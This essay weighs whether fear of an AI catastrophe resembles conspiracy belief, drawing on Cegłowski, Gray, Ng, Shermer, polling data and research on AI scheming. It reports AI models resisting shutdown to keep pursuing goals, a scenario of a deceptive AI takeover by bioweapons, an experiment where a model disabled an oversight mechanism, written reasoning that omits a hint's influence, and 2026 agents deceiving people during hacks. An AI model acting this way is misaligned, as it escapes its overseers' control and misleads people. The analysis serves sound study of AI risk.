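The standard illustration is a machine that runs a paper clip factory and ends up turning everything into paper clips. In Cegłowski's retelling, it kills people because their blood contains useful iron, not because it is evil. Matthew Gray extended the argument in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to make advanced AI safe. He argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running, since it can't make paper clips once someone has switched it off. It could therefore resist its operators even if nobody had designed it to preserve itself.

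Some people who accept this argument also imagine a long deception. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), by the blogger alex wennerberg, quotes a scenario from the website AI 2027 in which an AI silently infects almost everyone with biological weapons and then triggers them with a chemical spray. An enemy this patient and capable has a lot in common with Hofstadter's "amoral superman". But each added detail makes a scenario less probable, and the general argument doesn't depend on any particular scenario.

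### Why critics compare the two beliefs

Heaven argues that belief in AGI, whether hopeful or fearful, often involves magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a desire for transcendence, and that it serves the interests of powerful technology companies. The Genetic Literacy Project, a science website, reprinted a passage in which he describes believers who feel "privileged (or doomed)" to live through a huge change. In their title for the excerpt (2025), the website's editors called the fear of smarter-than-human AI "just another conspiracy theory" and left out the hope. If expecting AGI is irrational, the criticism also applies to the industry's optimists.

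A longing for transcendence has more to do with religion than with plots, and Cegłowski openly compares fear of superintelligence to religion. He distinguishes the inside view, which examines the arguments for a belief, from the outside view, which looks at the people who hold it. Suppose strangers in robes come to your door and convince you that a UFO will arrive in two years. Even if you can't find a flaw in their reasoning, what you know about cults is a reason to distrust them. In Cegłowski's opinion, people who fear superintelligence have put a machine in the place of God. He says they call for everyone to act at once, ask for money, and imagine a few lone heroes saving the world by clever thinking.

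Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, focuses more on what people can gain from the fear. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, he suggests that it can help companies win investors or rules that burden their competitors. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) also emphasises investment. Ng suggests that others get attention, sell help with the new rules, or present themselves as saviours whose own product is safe. He has also seen people become more alarmist after being praised for mild warnings, and he thinks the wish to be consistent then makes some of them continue.

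Ng concedes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies. His list shows that some people could profit from exaggerating, but not how many do. He also discloses his own interest as a strong supporter of open source AI, which strict safety rules could restrict.

Other critics think the mistake is in how people perceive machines. Shermer (2026), in *AI Apocalypse Redux*, uses the same evolutionary argument as Barrett to explain why people look for hidden agents, with the example of a rustle in the grass. Amanda Gefter's Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is about tales in which AI develops a will to survive, seizes resources and manipulates people. She thinks these tales "say more about us than they do about language models".

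### A comparison by features

| Feature | Typical conspiracy theory | Fear of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Essential, because the plotters hide what they did | Optional, though an AI might hide its aims |
| Malice | The plotters want to do harm, or accept it for gain | The AI may be indifferent and its makers well-meaning |
| Competence | The plotters are very capable | The AI is very capable, but its makers can't control it |
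| Timing | Usually a past event or present situation | A future event |
| Someone in charge | The plotters | Nobody, unless an AI takes over |
| Advocates | Named authors and anonymous accounts | Mostly named researchers, executives and campaigners |
| Openness to refutation | Believers can blame missing evidence on a cover-up | Researchers can test some of the steps, but not the final outcome |
| Possible reward | Secret knowledge and someone to blame | A part in saving the world |

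Critics rarely mention the difference shown in the row on competence. Conspiracy theorists tend to overestimate how well officials can carry out a plan, whereas people who fear an AI catastrophe expect companies and governments to fail at a hard task. Cegłowski argues that engineers can't even build a secure webcam, so nobody should expect them to give a superintelligent machine perfect values. He offers this as an objection to people who fear a catastrophe, but most of them would agree with it. Gray replies that it is a good reason to build AI systems for limited tasks, so that nobody has to get everything right on the first attempt.

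The advocates are also unusually open about what they believe. The blog post by wennerberg quotes two researchers who published their odds. Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would seriously disrupt people's lives within a year, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a probability above 10% that AI would kill everyone within a decade. These estimates may be wrong, but critics can dispute them because they are specific and public. The calculations about how many people can keep a secret don't apply here, because there is no secret to leak.

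### Whether evidence could change a believer's mind

The claim that an AI is hiding its aims is hard to disprove, like the claim that plotters are hiding evidence of their plot. A worried person might treat a model's bad behaviour in a test as proof of danger, and its good behaviour as a sign that it is waiting for a better moment.

Suppose a test flags 40% of models that have a harmful hidden aim and 5% of harmless ones. Failing the test multiplies the odds that a model has such an aim by eight (40 ÷ 5), and passing reduces them to about 63% of what they were (60 ÷ 95). If harmful models hide their aim so well that the test flags only 5% of them, neither result changes the odds. A pass can therefore be little or no evidence that a model is harmless, but it is evidence of a harmful aim only if harmful models pass more often than harmless ones.

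Unlike people investigating a secret service, AI researchers can train a model to hide an aim, measure how often a test catches it, and then improve the test. In 2016 Cegłowski could still compare AI risk with string theory because it was "completely inaccessible to experiment". Ten years later, researchers run many experiments on whether models deceive, although nobody can safely test what a superintelligent model would do.

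Forecasts with a date are also open to evidence, though it accumulates slowly. An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that the true chance of a disaster is Shlegeris's 20% or 0.1%. If the year passes without one, the odds in favour of the 20% estimate fall from 1 to about 0.8 (0.8 ÷ 0.999), and the observer's confidence in it drops from 50% to 44%. After five such forecasts and five quiet years, it would be about 25%. A single quiet year is therefore too little evidence to give up the estimate, but 20 of them should reduce confidence in it.

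Many critics judge the fear by the record of earlier apocalyptic predictions. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse AI*, appealed to the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". This record is weaker evidence against predictions of extinction than it seems. As the essay *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* points out, nobody would be left to record a success, so historians will always find a success rate of zero, however good the forecasts were. The essay still argues that the resemblance to religious narratives should make AI predictions somewhat less credible, though how much is uncertain.

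The record is more informative about lesser disasters because they would have left witnesses. Mueller (2026) collects predictions of such disasters in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inescapably towards a nuclear war. Eminent people can clearly be far too sure that a disaster is coming, although the danger may have been real even if the disaster never happened.

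Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a record of successes and failures, gives a rough idea of what such a history is worth. If 50 comparable predictions had failed and none had come true, the probability for the next one would be

(0 + 1) / (50 + 2) = 1.9%

The number 50 is invented, and people can disagree about which predictions are comparable. A result like this would be a good reason to doubt Hubinger's figure. But a 2% chance of human extinction would still justify considerable effort to prevent it, just as it is sensible to run from a rustle in the grass.

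In 2017 Shermer was also reassured that AI was developing gradually, which he thought left plenty of time to build safeguards. In an article of December 2026 he describes "rapid advancement in AI capability in recent months", so this reason for reassurance is now much weaker.

Gray objects to the whole method. He writes that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost their money. The only reliable way to win such a bet was to study the engineering. The story that opens Cegłowski's talk supports this. In 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, someone asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and they were right. From the outside, the question must have looked like a typical apocalyptic fantasy, since it came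 from people who thought their own work might end the world. Cegłowski tells the story to point out that scientists understood nuclear reactions far better than they understand minds. But poor understanding makes it harder to show either that AI is safe or that it is dangerous.

Gray also says what would change his mind. He would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any one of five claims:

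- A machine can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
- Other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power.
- Machines could use that ability to improve themselves, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
- Companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents that pursue a set objective.
- It would be easier to build a capable machine without empathy than one with it.

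A critic can dispute any of these claims without discussing Gray's personality. The claim about speed is particularly testable, because researchers can measure how much AI is accelerating AI development.

### Lost control and large causes

The argument for an AI catastrophe offers very little compensatory control, because nobody in it is in charge. The companies are competing, nobody fully controls the technology, and in the worst outcome humans lose control permanently. If helplessness made people believe in dangers from AI, they should prefer a version with a human plotter, such as a cabal that uses AI to enslave everyone, over one in which engineers make a mistake.

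Enemyship fits somewhat better, because a superintelligence could be a single enemy that replaces many scattered dangers. Cegłowski complains that people who take superintelligence seriously must rank it above malaria, war and global warming. Researchers could test the enemyship explanation by checking whether people worry less about other dangers after reading about AI. The larger experiments on lost control give little reason to expect a strong effect.

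This question will be hard to settle with surveys, because anyone who fears that AI is escaping human control will probably report that AI makes them feel less in control. Zhao and colleagues asked about plots but not accidents, and Lin and colleagues' scale mixes plots with forecasts. A better study would measure people's sense of control over things such as work and health, and use separate questions for accidental and deliberate catastrophes.

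Even a clear correlation between fear of AI and conspiracy mentality would be hard to interpret, because suspicion of powerful companies can either increase or reduce that fear. One suspicious person may think the companies are hiding how dangerous their models are, while another may think, like the writer at Health Impact News, that the companies invented the danger. In a survey, these effects could cancel out and produce a correlation near zero, even though suspicion had strongly influenced both people.

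Proportionality bias should make some versions of an AI catastrophe harder to believe in, because a badly specified goal or an engineer's oversight seems too small to end human history. A superintelligent machine seems a more fitting cause, so the bias might make people prefer stories about a powerful, scheming AI to duller ones about software that many institutions rely on and nobody can correct.

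### Seeing a mind in the machine

In Shermer's example of a rustle in the grass, a person infers an unseen agent from a noise. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the rumours about the outages of November 2026, which he thinks were unconnected. It applies less well to fear of advanced AI, because AI companies say openly that they are building agents, and the dispute is about what those agents will do. Shermer himself thinks AI is already making hackers more effective, because one person with a model can now do work that used to take a team of specialists.

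People can still easily read too much into a machine's behaviour. Gefter describes a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television in 2024. In Harari's account, GPT-4 could not solve the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so it went to a website where people offer to do odd jobs and asked a worker to solve one, pretending to have poor eyesight. Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading" and refers to transcripts of the experiment, which show the researchers' part in it. Leaving out that part makes GPT-4 seem like a cunning machine acting on its own initiative.

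In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply this criticism to the whole field of research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of aims that conflict with what people intended. They compare this research with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which observers took for real language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose famous 16-sign sentence was mostly a repeated demand for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realising it.

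Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including striking anecdotes, missing comparison conditions and loose talk of what models "know" or "want". In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then let it discover that its developers wanted something else and that it could disable an oversight mechanism. It sometimes disabled the mechanism. A model that takes its instructions literally might do the same, so the result is poor evidence that it had a secret aim of its own.

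They think the evidence was too weak for strong claims "either way", and they do not conclude that the danger is imaginary. They want better experiments because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. They also give reasons to expect scheming. Training often rewards something slightly different from what the developers want. Models learn from human writing, which is full of deceit, and agents already set themselves intermediate goals nobody asked for, such as downloading software to finish a task.

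Some of the experiments they review do include a proper comparison. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The hint often made a model switch to the suggested answer, but the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 20% to 30% of the time, so it usually left out a real cause of the answer. This doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything, and people also leave out influences they aren't aware of. But an accidental omission can be as misleading as a deliberate one for anyone who relies on the written reasoning to supervise the model.

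The incidents of 2026 have since weakened the objection that deception appears only when researchers script it. AI agents deceived people during real hacks that the companies had not planned. Concealment by AI models is now documented, but whether any model has kept up a hidden aim over a long period is a separate question, and Summerfield and colleagues' advice about comparison conditions still applies to it.

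People can also underestimate a machine's danger by imagining that it is more human than it is. Cegłowski jokes that the paper clip machine would probably write poems about paper clips or get into arguments online, and that a conscious advertising program would drive itself off a cliff in despair. But he does believe that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations. Gray answers that a system can make complicated plans to reach a simple goal, as a corporation does when it tries to maximise its value. If people tend to see human qualities in machines, some will imagine hatred and others boredom, kindness or a conscience.

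### The spread of the fear and the wish to be special

If people feared an AI catastrophe mainly because few others did, the fear should lose its appeal as it spreads. It has now spread widely. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 people in October 2025, 53% already thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

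The blogger wennerberg has a very different impression, which is that very few people outside a small community take the predictions seriously. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Both impressions can be right, because people can be "concerned" about something they think is unlikely. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction has good reason to be concerned, but may still find it absurd to organise a career around it.

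The figures over time are more useful for testing psychological explanations. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. There is no sign that the fear became less attractive to liberals as it became more common. But these are totals for each group, so some early believers may have lost interest while a larger number of new ones joined. Only a study that follows the same people could show whether that happened.

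Personality also doesn't easily explain a rise of 19 points in three years. People's need for uniqueness and general readiness to suspect plots should not have changed that much so quickly, and certainly not among liberals alone. AI changed a great deal, but conservatives could see that too. Party loyalty and different news sources are more likely explanations for the gap between the groups. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports another survey from September 2026, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Some Republicans may have been following President Trump, who had called the danger a hoax a few days earlier. But liberals and conservatives could also have moved apart before that, and these surveys cannot separate the possible causes.

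The chance to save the world is a more plausible reward than rarity, but very few people can have it, because almost none of the 73% work on AI safety or expect to. For those who do, the reward could be considerable. Cegłowski mocks an industry full of rich men who think they are Batman, none of whom wants a supporting role. Gray accepts that people who work on the problem might develop a hero complex, and hopes that the work will come to feel like normal research as more people join.

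Someone who worked on AI safety mainly to be a hero should be disappointed by evidence that the danger is small. Researchers could test for this by giving AI safety staff two equally rigorous studies, one suggesting that the danger is smaller than they thought and the other that it is larger, and seeing whether they judge the reassuring one more harshly. The same test would be worth giving to people who build AI, because an engineer who expects to cure diseases with superintelligence has as flattering a role as one who expects to prevent a disaster. Wanting to be important in history therefore doesn't predict which side a person will take.

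### Reasons to want to disbelieve

In The Skeptic, Dow writes that AI touches all three kinds of motive behind conspiracy belief. Uncertainty is an obvious case, since even the people who build the most advanced systems disagree sharply about what will happen next. But a person can escape that uncertainty by deciding either that the danger is nonsense or that everyone is doomed.

| Need or interest | How fear of AI might satisfy it | How disbelief might satisfy it |
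|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The future has a definite shape | The question is closed |
| Safety | People can prepare for a danger they have identified | There is nothing to prepare for |
| Feeling special | Seeing a danger that others miss | Seeing through a panic that fools others |
| Belonging | Joining a movement to prevent a catastrophe | Agreeing with colleagues or a party that mocks the idea |
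| Money and status | Grants, jobs and attention | Freedom to develop and sell AI with fewer restrictions |

The table lists possible motives but doesn't show how common or strong each one is. The desire for safety is probably the most obvious reason to disbelieve, since few people like to think that their children may not grow up. Yet 53% of the participants in the Yahoo News survey said that AI would probably destroy humanity. Either this desire is weaker than one might expect, or people can agree with a frightening statement in a survey without being disturbed by it.

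SmarterArticles favours something like the second explanation. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Many people who hear a warning about extinction go back to a chatbot within the hour. They may not really believe the warning, but a sincere believer might also keep using chatbots, because one person who stops loses a useful tool without noticeably reducing the risk. Willingness to support costly regulation would be a better measure of belief, because the support of many people together can make a difference.

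For people in the industry, disbelief has more tangible advantages. A developer who thinks the danger is science fiction doesn't have to justify going to work each day, as one who accepted Hubinger's estimate would. Ng's observation about consistency applies here too, since someone who has publicly ridiculed the danger for ten years will find it embarrassing to change position, just as someone who has warned about it for that long will. A company can have both kinds of motive at once, if it talks about extinction to impress investors and plays down the danger of a particular product in order to release it.

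Cegłowski offers a more principled reason for disbelief. He knows he is easily persuaded, because late-night radio programmes about UFOs used to frighten him so much that he had to stop his car under a streetlight. He cites what the writer Scott Alexander calls "epistemic learned helplessness", which means refusing to accept an argument merely because one can't answer it. Alexander had read several alternative histories by cranks and found each one convincing, although they contradicted one another. Ignoring clever arguments for strange conclusions is a sensible policy for people who are so easily persuaded, but it means they keep their existing beliefs whether or not those are true. Someone who followed it in 1938 would have rejected many crank theories, and also the idea that splitting atoms could destroy a city.

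Gray's test for a good argument is whether it is more persuasive when its conclusion is true than when it is false. If a clown says that two and two make five, you can show that this leads to a contradiction. You can also reply that he is only a clown, but that reply works just as well when he says they make four. By this standard, "you want to be a hero" and "you want to feel safe" are equally poor replies in the dispute about AI, because a critic can make either one whether or not the danger is real.
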